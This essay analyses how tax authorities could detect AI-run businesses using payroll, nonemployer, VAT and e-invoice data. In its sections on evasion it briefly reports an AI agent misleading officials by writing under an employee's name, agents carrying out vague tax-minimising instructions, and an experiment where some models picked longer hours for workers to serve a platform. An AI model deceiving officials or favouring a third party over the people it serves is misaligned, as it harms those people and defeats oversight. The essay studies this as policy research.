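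Most applications also never lead to an employer business. The U.S. Census Bureau projects that 27,867 of October's applications, or 5.6%, will do so within four quarters. The statistical model behind this projection is based on little recent data. At the time of the February release, the Bureau had payroll records of new employers only through the end of 2023, so it had full one-year outcomes only for applications filed by December 2022, the month after ChatGPT appeared. If founders have since learned to manage without staff, the projections may be too high, and the Bureau could take years to find out.

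Since May 2019, each application has had to give the tax number of a responsible person. The Census Bureau does not receive this number, but the IRS could use it to count how many companies each person has registered. Someone responsible for 50 new companies without employees might be running them with agents, as users of Polsia try to do. A landlord who puts every building in a separate company would look the same, so the count would need the same industry comparison as the payroll ratio.

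### What the Nasdaq study can attribute to AI

Press reports that link the rise in registrations to AI are often based on *AI Is Enabling More Entrepreneurship*, a June 2026 study by the Nasdaq economist Michael Normyle. According to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026), the study found that applications from one-person firms had risen more than 20% since early 2025, while applications from firms likely to hire had stayed largely flat. Nearly half of the growth came from industries that have widely adopted AI, such as technology, finance and professional services.

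Normyle explains the method in an interview in *The One-Person Business Boom* (Praissman and Normyle, 2026). The Census Bureau labels some applications "high-propensity", meaning likely to lead to a business with employees, because of their industry, legal form or hiring plans. Normyle treated nearly all the others as one-person businesses and compared their growth in each sector with how much the sector uses AI and how exposed it is to AI. When the study came out, monthly applications were about 60,000 above their early-2025 level. By August they were about 90,000 above it.

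Information, finance and professional services produced nearly half of the growth in Normyle's count, but they made up only about 21% of all applications in the Census figures for February 2026. Applications in these industries therefore grew much faster than in the rest. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, since Normyle counted only solo applications and may have drawn the industries' boundaries differently, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

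Other researchers have found similar patterns. Gallacher finds that business applications in professional services have grown more than average since ChatGPT's release, while those in construction, which is less exposed to AI, have lagged. A researcher interviewed by the Hoover Institution describes preliminary evidence that solo businesses and self-employment are growing faster in sectors and occupations exposed to AI.

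None of these comparisons shows whether a particular applicant used AI, let alone whether an agent runs the resulting business. Sectors that use a lot of AI differ from construction in other ways too. A consultant can start work from home, so consulting may attract more people when jobs are scarce. Normyle mentions the soft labour market as a possible influence. Axios adds that tax changes pushed some sellers on platforms such as Etsy and eBay to register, which would have raised the number of solo applications without any new businesses starting.

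Estimating what would have happened without AI requires different evidence. The payroll company Gusto surveyed new owners for *2026 New Business Formation*, and 60% said they had used AI to help start their business. Half said it made the process significantly faster or cheaper, but only 3% said they probably would not have started without it. If the number of solo applications rises by 20%, the additional applicants make up about 17% of the new total. Taken at face value, Gusto's 3% would account for less than a fifth of the additional applicants.

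That calculation is rough, because owners may misjudge what made them act and Gusto's respondents probably differ from the average applicant. I still expect that AI has affected how these people work more than whether they registered.

### Counting businesses without employees

Unlike business applications, which record an intention to start a business, the Census Bureau's Nonemployer Statistics count businesses that had sales. The Bureau compiles them from income tax returns supplied by the IRS and leaves out businesses with annual receipts below $1,000, or below $1 in construction. The United States had 30,427,808 nonemployer establishments in 2023, up from 29,811,495 in 2022, according to Morris County EDC's *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story*.

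Nonemployers' receipts came to about $1.8 trillion, an average of roughly $59,000 each. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* equates this to 6.4% of GDP, but receipts are sales before costs, so the comparison overstates their share of the economy. All American businesses together had $50.0 trillion of receipts that year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Data About Characteristics of Employer and Nonemployer Business* (2025). Nonemployers therefore made less than 4% of sales, though they were more than three quarters of establishments.

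The number of nonemployers, or businesses without paid employees, was growing well before AI agents could run a business. It rose by an average of 2.7% a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 1.1% for employers, and the fastest recent growth was in 2021 and 2022. About a fifth of the 2023 increase, nearly 122,000 businesses, came from taxi and limousine services that had no employees because the owner did the driving.

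The statistics also arrive late. The Bureau published the 2023 edition in May 2025 and the 2024 edition on 29 September 2026, according to *Census Bureau Releases 2024 Nonemployer Statistics* (2026). At that pace, a business that opened in January 2026 would not appear in the statistics until well into 2028.

A more serious problem is that the U.S. Census Bureau's cleaning rules may remove the businesses that a warning system needs to find. The Bureau sets a maximum for receipts in each industry and drops businesses above it, because it assumes that anyone selling that much must have employees somewhere. Its example is a restaurant with large receipts and no staff. The rule makes sense for catching missing payroll records, but an AI-run firm with $2 million in sales and no wages could look like the same error. The Bureau also moves some businesses to another category because it assumes their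 industry requires employees, so a new-car dealer without staff becomes a used-car dealer.

The Bureau last revised the maximums for 2022 and advises against treating the yearly figures as a continuous series. A tax authority has the original returns, so it could count the businesses that the Bureau discards and check whether their number is rising. This first test would take little work and would be better than using the published total.

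Published statistics are not enough to calculate a payroll ratio for the whole economy. *Census Bureau Releases New Annual Integrated Economic Survey Data* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) describes a survey that collects revenue, expenses and payroll, but only from employers. The Bureau publishes nonemployers' receipts but not their purchases, so their value added is unknown outside the tax files.

### What payroll records show about AI and jobs

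Economists have used payroll records to study the related question of whether AI reduces employment in firms run by people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. They grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age in each group.

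Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. This compares jobs within the same firm at the same time, so firms shrinking for unrelated reasons would not explain the decline. The number of software developers in that age group was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses among young workers were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

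The records do not show which employers had adopted AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and those cuts may have affected the youngest staff most. Comparing workers within the same firm only partly solves this problem, because a company short of money may cut junior programmers before junior nurses.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had data on AI use, which the ADP study lacked. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared users of AI chatbots with non-users before and after the tools arrived and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation. They could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about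 3% of their working time.

The two results are compatible. The Danish study measured workers of all ages using chatbots in the first two years, and an employer can stop hiring graduates without cutting anyone else's pay or hours. The study was also too early to cover agents that can work alone for a day.

Evidence from 2026 has not settled the matter. In August, Normyle said that AI's effect on jobs was "really not showing up in the data". He cited research that attributes the falling share of junior hiring more to remote work than to AI, and noted that job openings for software engineers on the hiring site Indeed had risen 20% in a year. That rise doesn't refute the ADP result, because job openings don't measure young developers' employment. In Gusto's survey, businesses that did not plan to add staff in 2026 ranked AI low among their reasons, behind uncertain demand and other productivity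 improvements.

Even the ADP result would be of little direct use for detecting AI-run businesses. If young workers in exposed jobs earn 5% of the consultancy's wages and their number falls by 13%, the consultancy's payroll drops by less than 1% and its ratio moves from 0.563 to 0.559. A business that agents have run from the start is even harder to find this way, because it has never had a payroll that could shrink and is not a client of any payroll company.

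### Following businesses over time

It would be better to follow each group of new businesses from registration. An analyst could take every retailer that registered in the first quarter of 2026 and count those that reached $500,000 of sales within a year without paying wages. The analyst would then remove businesses with contractors, leased staff or an affiliate that employs people, and compare the result with the same count for retailers that registered in 2019. If the count rose from 40 in every 10,000 to 120, the way people run shops would have changed. A similar rise among property companies would point to a tax change or some other common cause.

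Information about the owners could narrow the search further. *Business Owners and the Self-Employed*, a Census Bureau working paper, uses a dataset that links tens of millions of businesses without employees to their owners and tracks moves between self-employment and salaried jobs. An analyst could use such records to find owners who work full-time elsewhere while their business sells $2 million a year without staff. These owners can't be doing all the work themselves in the evenings, but a supplier or an unpaid spouse might be doing it instead of an AI agent.

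To find businesses that change hands, such as the ones Skyfall buys, the analyst would look for companies that report a new owner and stop paying wages but keep making sales.

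## What tax authorities lose when businesses have few employees

A payroll report is useful to a tax authority partly because the employee it names knows whether it is accurate. When a business stops employing people, the authority loses that check as well as the headcount. Some of the best evidence on the value of such checks comes from Denmark, where researchers measured how much income people hid when nobody else reported it.

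### The Danish audit experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, put the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that a third party had reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so these rates imply that Danes hid only about 2% of their income. Kleven and colleagues also found that earlier audits and threatening letters affected self-reported income but not third-party income, where there was little evasion left to find.

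Although the officials chose at random whom to audit, people were not randomly assigned to wage work or self-employment, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of people who work for themselves. Auditors also miss income that leaves no trace, so the true rates are probably higher, especially for self-reported income.

Even so, a modest shift away from wages could substantially increase the share of income that is hidden. If third parties reported 85% of income instead of 95%, and both evasion rates stayed the same, that share would rise from about 2% to nearly 6%. That estimate is probably too high for AI-run businesses that sell online, because payment processors report their takings, which leaves them less room to hide sales than a builder who accepts cash.

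### Why a large firm struggles to keep false books

In principle, an employer and an employee could easily defeat third-party reporting by agreeing to report half the real wage and share the tax they save. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez 2015; published in *Economica* in 2016) offers a model of why this rarely happens in large firms, even though audits are rare and fines are low.

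The model starts with a firm that needs accurate records to plan production and pay people correctly. To cheat, the firm must therefore keep a true set of books for itself and a false set for the tax authority, and many employees see the true set. The employer and the employee must both report each wage to the authority, which audits any mismatch, so cheating requires everyone to agree on the same false figures.

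If all the employees could bind themselves to stay silent forever, they would report no wages and pay no tax. But people fall out with their boss or have a change of conscience, and sometimes someone shows an inspector the wrong file by accident. Suppose that each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of revealing the true books. The chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the authority then collects the evaded tax plus a fine equal to a fraction *f* of it, the average cost of evading $1 of tax is:

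(1 + *f*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Cheating pays only if this cost is below $1. The table uses a fine of 50% and an illustrative 2% chance that each person reveals the books.

| People who know the true books | Chance that at least one reveals them | Average cost of evading $1 of tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $0.03 |
| 10 | 18% | $0.27 |
| 60 | 70% | $1.05 |

With these numbers, cheating is no longer profitable once a firm has 55 people, even though the fine is the same for a firm of ten as for a firm of sixty. The authority does not need to audit large firms more often.

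Rewards for informers lower the number of employees at which the fraud breaks down. In another version of the model, an employee who reports the firm receives a share of whatever the authority recovers. If ten employees each hide the same amount, each owes a tenth of the total bill, so a 15% reward exceeds the informer's own bill. With that reward, no firm with more than six people could sustain the fraud. According to Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, the US tax authority pays informers 15% to 30% in cases above $2 million. But they acknowledge that real informers may also lose their jobs and their friends at work, so the real threshold is higher.

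A firm can also limit how many people know that it is cheating. If employees see only their own pay records, the model predicts that the firm will misreport the wages of a few highly paid people and report everyone else's honestly. This resembles real corporate tax shelters, which only a handful of accountants may understand.

The evidence is consistent with the model but does not prove it. In random audits of Danish firms in 2007, officials found evasion equal to 4.7% of revenue among firms with no employees and a much lower rate among firms with many. But small firms also differ from large ones in other ways, such as handling more cash. The mechanism also depends on employees looking at what their employer reports. Where tax authorities withhold tax and complete returns automatically, employees may never check, and Kleven, Kreiner and Saez leave open whether this weakens the effect.

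### A firm with one owner and many agents

Nobody has tested the model on an AI-run business, so this example is an inference. Suppose a consultancy has an owner and nine employees who all know the true books. If the owner replaces the employees with agents, the number of people who could expose a fraud falls from ten to one. By the table's figures, the average cost of evading $1 of tax falls from $0.27 to $0.03.

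One-person businesses have never had employees who could report tax evasion. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez show that no scheme of fines and rewards will make a sole owner report honestly if the tax authority depends on someone coming forward. The losses used to be limited because one person can do only so much work, and a business that needed more had to hire people who could become witnesses. AI agents could let a business reach $2 million or $20 million in sales without hiring anyone.

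The same paper links the growth of firms to the growth of government. Taxes in rich countries typically raised less than 10% of GDP until about a century ago and now raise 35% to 50% in most of the countries it covers. In the model, much of this rise comes from larger firms, whose reports made income easier to tax. Wars and the spread of voting probably mattered too. If firm size was as important as the model implies, an economy of firms with very few employees and very large sales would be harder to tax than today's.

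The agents themselves might act as a check, since a model trained to refuse fraud could decline to prepare a false return, perhaps more reliably than a frightened bookkeeper. But if one copy of a model accepts an instruction, the others probably will too, so a business that uses sixty copies may be little more likely to be exposed than one that uses a single agent. The owner can also try another model or fill in the return by hand.

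An owner may not have to ask for fraud outright. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that people requested more cheating when they could get a machine to cheat without telling it precisely what to do. "Keep our tax bill as low as possible" is an instruction of this kind. Agents can also mislead officials without being told to, as Mona did by writing under an employee's name.

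Some outside checks remain. Business customers who claim VAT credits still report their purchases, and payment processors report sales. An online business that takes no cash could be easier to check than a family restaurant with five staff. But the owner would have more freedom to invent costs, because nobody else inside the firm would know that the supplier on an invoice did no work.

### Whether logs can replace employees

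Software can leave better records than people do. An agent can log every message, price change and purchase to the second, while an employee may not remember why they ordered something last March. Skyfall's software already logs its agents' decisions. An inspector with a complete and accurate log could learn far more from it than from a payroll file.

The owner usually controls the agent's log and can choose what it records, delete old entries or switch logging off. With an agent's help, the owner could also produce a false log that matches the false accounts, which would once have required a bookkeeper willing to do slow work and keep it secret. Technical methods can reveal later changes to a log if someone outside the firm keeps a digital fingerprint of the original, but they can't show that the owner recorded everything.

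Other companies hold records that the owner can't easily change. The company that supplies the AI model knows how much an account used it and may keep some of the text for a time. But it has no strong reason to report fraud by its own customer, and it can't easily spot fraud because it has never seen the owner's tax return. A bank has reliable payment records and must by law report some of them, but a payment to a wholesaler looks the same whether a person or an agent decided to make it.

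The most detailed evidence about decisions is therefore also the easiest for the owner to alter. Logs would still help an inspector who already had a reason to investigate and the power to demand them, especially if the law required businesses to keep them. But they would be less useful than the employee in the model, who can come forward before anyone suspects a problem.

### What a wage record contains

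Employees also help a tax authority understand what a business does. The table compares the information in a fairly complete wage record with the closest equivalent for an agent. Countries collect different information, and employers may record hours and occupations without reporting them. The comparison is inferred from how the records work, since no tax authority keeps an equivalent record for agents.

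| Wage record | What an official can do with it | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | Compare the wage with that person's tax return, or interview them | An account, usually in the owner's name |
| A place of work | Visit it, or assign the job to a region | A data centre that may be in another country |
| Hours | Judge whether the staff could have produced the output | Computing use, which varies with the model and task |
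| An occupation | Tell a manager from a cashier | Instructions that the owner can rewrite at any time |
| A second party who wants the record to be accurate | Learn of an error or fraud from someone else | Usually none |

A named employee matters even if the business pays all its tax. An official who suspected that an AI ran Andon Market could ask a shop assistant, "Who sets your shifts?", and the answer would probably settle the matter. At an online shop with no staff, the official could ask only the owner. Officials would therefore have fewer ways to confirm a system's warnings about the businesses that agents run most completely.

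Computing would be hard to use as a substitute for hours worked because the amount needed for the same work is not stable. Two agents might use very different amounts to answer the same customer, and next year's model might use a tenth as much. An analyst who converted tokens into working hours would have to revise the conversion with almost every new model.

Employees do not always want accurate records, since understating their wages also lowers their own tax. In parts of Eastern Europe, small firms commonly pay some wages in cash without recording them. Benefits can give employees a reason to correct the record. Japan lets laid-off workers claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid the contributions, and these claims help officials find employers who evaded them. Officials receive no such claim when an owner switches off an AI agent.

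### When tax records are accurate but incomplete

Even if a business hides nothing and the tax authority records its income correctly, the authority may not know what produced that income. The theoretical paper *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, September 2026) examines this problem for workers who let an AI agent choose how much they work.

Economists who design income taxes usually assume that people choose their own hours. Someone who has already balanced the pay from another hour against the effort loses almost nothing by working slightly more or less. So if a tax rise changes hours slightly, economists can mostly ignore the direct effect of that change on workers' wellbeing and concentrate on the tax itself.

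A worker's earnings may not reflect what the worker wants when an agent chooses the shifts. Suppose two couriers each earn $800 a week and let an agent accept shifts for them. After a tax rise, each agent cuts its courier's weekly earnings by $40. One courier had been given more shifts than she wanted and benefits from the extra rest, while the other had been given too few and is now worse off. Their tax records are identical, so the tax authority can't tell from them which courier benefited.

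Zhang and colleagues call income welfare-opaque when the same tax data are compatible with different effects on wellbeing. They prove that a tax reform can affect wellbeing differently in two economies with the same preferences, abilities, tax schedule, income distribution and response to taxes, because the agents follow different rules. More precise income data would not solve the problem, since the income figures are already correct.

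Another experiment tested how AI models behave when their instructions conflict. In 4,500 runs, five models chose a working week from 27 options between 5 and 70 hours, each scored for how good it was for the worker. When told only to choose the highest score, the models did so in 899 of 900 runs. When the instructions also included a platform's interest in getting more work done, Claude still chose the highest-scoring option in 711 of 720 runs. GPT-mini chose longer hours in 196 runs and shorter hours in 11, while Qwen chose longer hours in 132 and shorter hours in 92.

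Qwen's changes nearly cancelled out, leaving an average increase of only 0.15 hours a week. An official who saw only the average could easily conclude that the platform's instructions had almost no effect. The experiment shows that models given the same choices can follow noticeably different rules. It used invented workers and a scoring rule that the researchers designed, so it does not show how often real agents overwork people.

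The paper is about workers' wellbeing and doesn't prove that tax records can't reveal AI-run businesses, but the underlying problem also applies here. Two wholesalers can file identical, truthful returns when a person sets the prices at one and an agent sets them at the other. To recover the rule behind a choice, Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping records of the options available, the agent's instructions, the model version, the recommendation, any human override and the final action. Of these, an ordinary tax return reflects only the financial result of the final action.

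### How much revenue depends on labour

Governments have a large financial interest in wage records. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes provide about 36% of federal revenue and individual income taxes about 49%. Roughly a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income, and most of the rest from wages and retirement income.

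When a firm replaces an employee with an agent, the government loses the payroll and income tax on that wage. The agent itself owes no tax because, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out, AI systems are not taxable persons. The government may recover some of the money by taxing the firm's higher profit or the AI supplier's, but profits are easier to shift abroad or defer than wages.

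A companion paper, *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), calculates the most that labour taxes could raise. The maximum revenue, as a share of output, is *s* ÷ (1 + *e* × *s*), where *s* is labour's share of output and *e* measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes take more of their pay. If *e* is 0.5 and labour receives two thirds of output, the maximum is 50%. If labour's share falls to 20%, the maximum falls to about 18%, less than the roughly 25% of GDP that all American taxes raise today.

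These are shares, so the amount of money could still grow. If output tripled while labour's share fell to 20%, the maximum amount would be slightly higher than before. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that total labour earnings could rise or fall. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, doubts that labour's share will fall. He considers the concern about the tax base likely overstated and advises governments not to change what they tax on the assumption that labour income will decline.

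If labour's share of income does fall, Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes. They also describe a later, hypothetical stage in which AI systems run AI companies and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little profit or wages to tax. Governments would then have to consider taxing the resources those systems accumulate.

A move to consumption taxes could also weaken the case for detailed wage records, although this inference appears in neither paper. Tax authorities would have good reason to spend more on sales data and less on payroll data. Employers could fairly ask why they still had to file detailed quarterly reports for a tax that raised less each year. The OECD's advice to collect only necessary data would support them.

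Governments would still need earnings records to run pensions and unemployment insurance, and more people might need support. They would therefore probably keep collecting records for those who still had jobs, though perhaps less often or with less information about the employer. That could be enough to calculate a pension but not to compare this year's new retailers with those of 2019, which requires similar payroll data for both groups. A government that wanted to preserve the comparison could keep requiring the quarterly headcount for statistical purposes, which would mean little extra work for employers whose payroll software already produces it.

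## Reading invoices and VAT chains

A business that replaces its staff with agents stops filing payroll reports, but it must still pay for the computing the agents run on. Under VAT, that purchase normally generates an invoice, so an official may learn more from the business's purchase invoices than from its empty payroll file.

### A computing bill at a 20% rate

Suppose a computing provider, which for simplicity buys nothing, sells €100,000 of services to an AI-run firm. The provider adds €20,000 of VAT and pays it to the tax authority. The firm uses the computing to produce market research, which it sells to a business client for €400,000 plus €80,000 of VAT. It subtracts the €20,000 of VAT it paid the provider and pays the tax authority the remaining €60,000.

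Each sale now appears in two businesses' records. The provider declares the computing as a sale and the firm declares it as a purchase, while the client claims a credit for the €80,000 of VAT that the firm charged. An authority that collects invoices as well as VAT return totals could see that the firm added €300,000 of value and bought only computing.

In most VAT systems, a business that buys services from a foreign supplier accounts for the tax itself, under a rule called the reverse charge. If the provider in this example is abroad, its invoice includes no VAT. The firm reports €20,000 of tax due on its purchase and claims a €20,000 credit on the same return. The two entries cancel out, so the firm pays the full €80,000 of VAT on its sales. The government collects as much as it would with a domestic provider, but all of it comes from the firm.

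The firm's own entry is then the only domestic VAT record of the computing. If the firm left out the purchase, it would still owe €80,000, so the authority would lose no VAT and have little reason to check. To confirm the purchase, an official would need the firm's copy of the invoice, the bank's record of the payment or help from the provider's government. This problem is likely to be common, because most countries import much of their AI. The EU partly addresses it by having suppliers in one member state report their total sales to each business customer in another, but a Californian provider files no such report.

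Finally, suppose the firm sells to consumers. If 8,000 people each pay €60, including €10 of VAT, the firm's sales and tax are the same as before. But consumers can't claim credits, so they have no reason to report what they bought. If the firm declared only half its sales, its VAT bill would fall from €80,000 to €40,000, and no other VAT return would show the missing sales.

| Provider | Buyers | Firm pays | Other domestic VAT record of the computing | Other VAT record of the firm's sales |
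|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | A business | €60,000 | The provider's | The client's |
| Abroad | A business | €80,000 | None | The client's |
| Abroad | Consumers | €80,000 | None | None |

The firm in the last row buys its main input from abroad and sells online to the public, as many AI-run businesses probably will. Officials can't check those purchases or sales against another domestic VAT return.

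Officials would have to rely on other records, such as the reports that EU rules require online platforms to file on their sellers' identities, takings and number of transactions. *France's approach to artificial intelligence by the French tax system* (Trescher, 2025) explains that French platforms file by 31 January for the previous year and can leave out people who made fewer than 30 sales of goods worth less than €2,000 in total. These reports don't cover a firm that sells only through its own website, so officials would depend on payment records.

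Businesses report sales to consumers in other EU countries on a return called the One Stop Shop, which gives totals for each country but doesn't name customers. They declared more than €38 billion of VAT in 2025 through this and a similar scheme for imports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU VAT reforms net €38 billion in 2025, reshape e-commerce taxation* (2026). More than 193,000 businesses had registered.

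### Whether firms report sales honestly

A matching record helps only if firms believe that someone might look at it. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested this in Chile, where the tax authority sent about 102,000 randomly chosen firms a letter warning that they could be audited if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter. At the time, most Chilean firms kept handwritten records, which officials normally saw only during an audit.

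The median VAT payment initially rose by about 12%, and the effect faded over about 15 months. The authority also sent about 18,500 firms a letter about new features on its website, and that letter produced no such increase.

Pomeranz then examined 133,156 firms that sold both to consumers and to other businesses. The warning made firms 1.33 percentage points more likely to declare higher consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to businesses, the increase was only 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant. An audit is more likely to uncover a hidden sale if the buyer has kept the invoice, so firms that had been hiding both kinds equally should have corrected their business sales first. The firms hardly changed the business sales they declared, which suggests they were already reporting them fairly honestly. The two kinds of sale may differ in other ways,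 but because each firm made both, differences between honest and dishonest owners can't explain the result.

A second experiment tested whether warning a firm of an audit changes how much VAT its trading partners pay. The authority picked 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that it suspected of evasion and told a random half to expect an audit. Officials later audited firms in both halves and recorded their trading partners. Suppliers of the warned firms became 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while their clients' payments did not change significantly. A firm that expects an audit wants invoices for everything it bought, and its suppliers then have to declare those sales. Because of delays and an earthquake, officials audited only 27% of the firms, but the audited firms in the two halves were similar.

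The Chilean results also qualify the argument that having employees deters a firm from cheating on tax. Smaller firms reacted more strongly to the warning letter, as that argument predicts, but they also sell more to consumers. When Pomeranz controlled for sales to consumers, the effect of size shrank by about 40% on one measure and two thirds on another. An AI-run firm that sells only to businesses may therefore find it harder to cheat than its lack of staff suggests.

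Invoices are less reliable when the buyer writes them. Chinese food processors used to issue their own invoices for farm produce, and some invented purchases. Wang's *Downstream Spillovers in Value Added Tax Enforcement* found that when a reform stopped this, the processors' VAT payments rose by 20.8% and their clients' by 18.1%. Similarly, a firm that reports its own purchases of foreign computing could exaggerate them, but this wouldn't lower its VAT because the tax and the credit cancel out.

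### Paying consumers to ask for receipts

The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to extend the VAT chain to consumers. Its Nota Fiscal Paulista programme gave shoppers a tax rebate and lottery tickets if they asked for receipts. They could also check online whether the shop had reported each sale and complain if it hadn't.

Naritomi's *Consumers as Tax Auditors* compared retailers, which sell mostly to the public, with wholesalers, which sell mostly to firms and already had a paper trail. The programme raised retailers' reported revenue by at least 21% over four years. Retailers also reported more purchases, but not enough to cancel the gain, and tax revenue was 9.3% higher after the state paid for the rewards. The comparison assumes that retailers and wholesalers would otherwise have grown at the same rate. It may understate the effect, since some wholesalers also sell to the public.

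The first complaint against a firm also led it to issue 7% more receipts and report 3% more revenue. To keep evading tax, a shop would have had to offer customers a discount worth more than the reward, which would have revealed to each of them that it was cheating.

Customers could therefore replace some of the witnesses that a firm without employees lacks. If each of the AI-run firm's 8,000 customers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a missing receipt, the chance of at least one report would be about 55%. But customers may not know whether a person set the price they paid.

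### What happened to costs in Ecuador

More accurate sales figures don't necessarily lead to accurate profits. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority added up firms' sales using purchases reported by their business customers, card sales and other records, and compared the totals with the revenue on the firms' income tax returns. It sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared too little. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 10% to 20% of these firms filed a corrected return.

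Firms that corrected their revenue raised it by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy when the notice gave the missing amount, but by only 36 cents when it didn't. In both cases, they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. In the sample notice, the authority's figure is $64,800 higher than the firm's. A typical firm that added that much revenue would also have added about $62,200 of costs, leaving roughly $2,600 of extra profit to tax. Firms most often raised "Other Administrative Costs", which officials would find hard to check.

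These were income tax returns. Naritomi points out that false costs are harder to claim under VAT, because one firm's credit has to match tax that another firm owes. Something similar may have happened in China. In the first quarter of 2026, 9,692 online platforms reported their sellers' income to the tax authority under rules introduced the year before, according to the Chinese business news report *国家税务总局：近9700家境内外平台履行涉税信息报送义务* (每经网, 2026). The invoices that small sellers on those platforms obtained from suppliers were worth 48% more in total than a year earlier. Some sellers may have inflated their costs once their sales were visible, but others may have started asking for invoices they had never needed before.

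Foreign computing would be an easy cost to invent. A false bill for €100,000 would leave a firm's VAT unchanged, but at a 25% corporate tax rate it would save €25,000 of income tax. Some human-run firms might therefore look as if they relied heavily on agents. AI-run firms could also go undetected, because some firms understate their costs. In 26% of Ecuadorian filings, firms reported lower costs than their suppliers and other outsiders had recorded. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a firm hiding sales may also hide purchases to look small and keep its profit margin looking normal. An AI-run firm that did this would probably hide its foreign computing bill first, because no domestic supplier would have reported it.

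### E-invoicing and the EU's timetable

E-invoices can show a firm's computing purchases separately, whereas a VAT return gives only totals. But the invoices identify the firm, not any AI agent running it, unless a government adds a field for the agent.

Italy has required e-invoices for most domestic sales since 2019. The seller sends each one to a government exchange, which checks it and forwards it to the buyer. Since 2022, an Italian business that buys services from abroad has also had to send the exchange an electronic document describing the purchase. These documents are valuable for tracking computing bought from foreign providers, even though the buyer writes them.

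In Brazil, a seller of goods needs the state tax authority to authorise the invoice before shipping, and shops issue a separate electronic invoice to consumers. Computing has mostly fallen under a municipal tax on services, which has its own invoices, so an analyst would have to combine state and municipal data. The system's effect on revenue is less certain than its reputation suggests, because few studies have measured it, according to *Effects of the electronic invoice program on the increase of state collection*.

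Indian businesses must register their invoices to other businesses on an official portal if their turnover is above a threshold, which the government cut to 50 million rupees in 2023. The portal returns a reference number and a QR code for each invoice. Each item on the invoice has a standard product or service code, which would make computing purchases easier to identify than they would be from a free-text description such as "monthly services". But many young AI-run businesses would be too small to have to register their own sales.

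The EU adopted its VAT in the Digital Age package in March 2025. Accountancy Europe's *VAT and the Digital Age* (2025) gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. The changes then take effect in stages, according to the European Commission's *VAT in the Digital Age* (2026). The last column of the table is an inference about what each change would mean for detecting AI-run businesses.

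| Date | Change | Likely effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The One Stop Shop covers more sales, including electric vehicle charging | Very little |
| 1 July 2028 | Platforms for short-term lets and passenger transport account for VAT as if they were the seller; the reverse charge becomes mandatory for suppliers established elsewhere | More purchases that only the buyer reports |
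| 1 July 2030 | Businesses issue e-invoices for sales to businesses in other member states and report them digitally | An invoice-level record when a provider in one member state sells computing to a firm in another |
| 1 January 2035 | Countries with their own real-time reporting systems align them with the EU's | Easier comparisons between countries |

The most useful change is more than three years away, which is too late for an early warning if AI-run businesses spread quickly. EU member states can act sooner, because since April 2025 they have had more freedom to require e-invoices for domestic sales.

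On 9 November 2026, EU governments agreed on further measures to improve VAT collection on goods that consumers order from outside the EU, according to the Council of the EU's *Taxation* (2026). This agreement is separate from the 2025 package and would do little to help track purchases of AI services.

### Purchases of computing as a signal

An analyst with invoices could start by calculating computing as a share of each firm's purchases. The figures below are invented.

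| Business | Computing | Other purchases | Wages | Computing as a share of purchases | Computing as a share of computing plus wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run consultancy | €100,000 | €25,000 | None | 80% | 100% |
| Human-run games studio | €100,000 | €25,000 | €400,000 | 80% | 20% |
| AI-run gift shop | €10,000 | €190,000 | None | 5% | 100% |
| Gift shop run by its owner | €1,000 | €190,000 | None | 0.5% | 100% |

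Computing's share of purchases can't distinguish the consultancy from the games studio, which needs computing for its products. It also makes the AI-run gift shop look ordinary, because stock accounts for most of what any shop buys. Adding wages distinguishes the studio, but then the owner who pays €1,000 for a website looks like an AI-run business. The best comparison uses both measures within one industry. For example, a gift shop that pays no wages and spends ten times as much on computing as similar shops is worth checking.

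The right threshold would change with the price of AI. If the consultancy's computing costs fell by 90%, computing would drop from 80% to 29% of its purchases, even though agents would be doing the same work. An analyst would do better to compare firms' shares within the same month than to set a fixed percentage.

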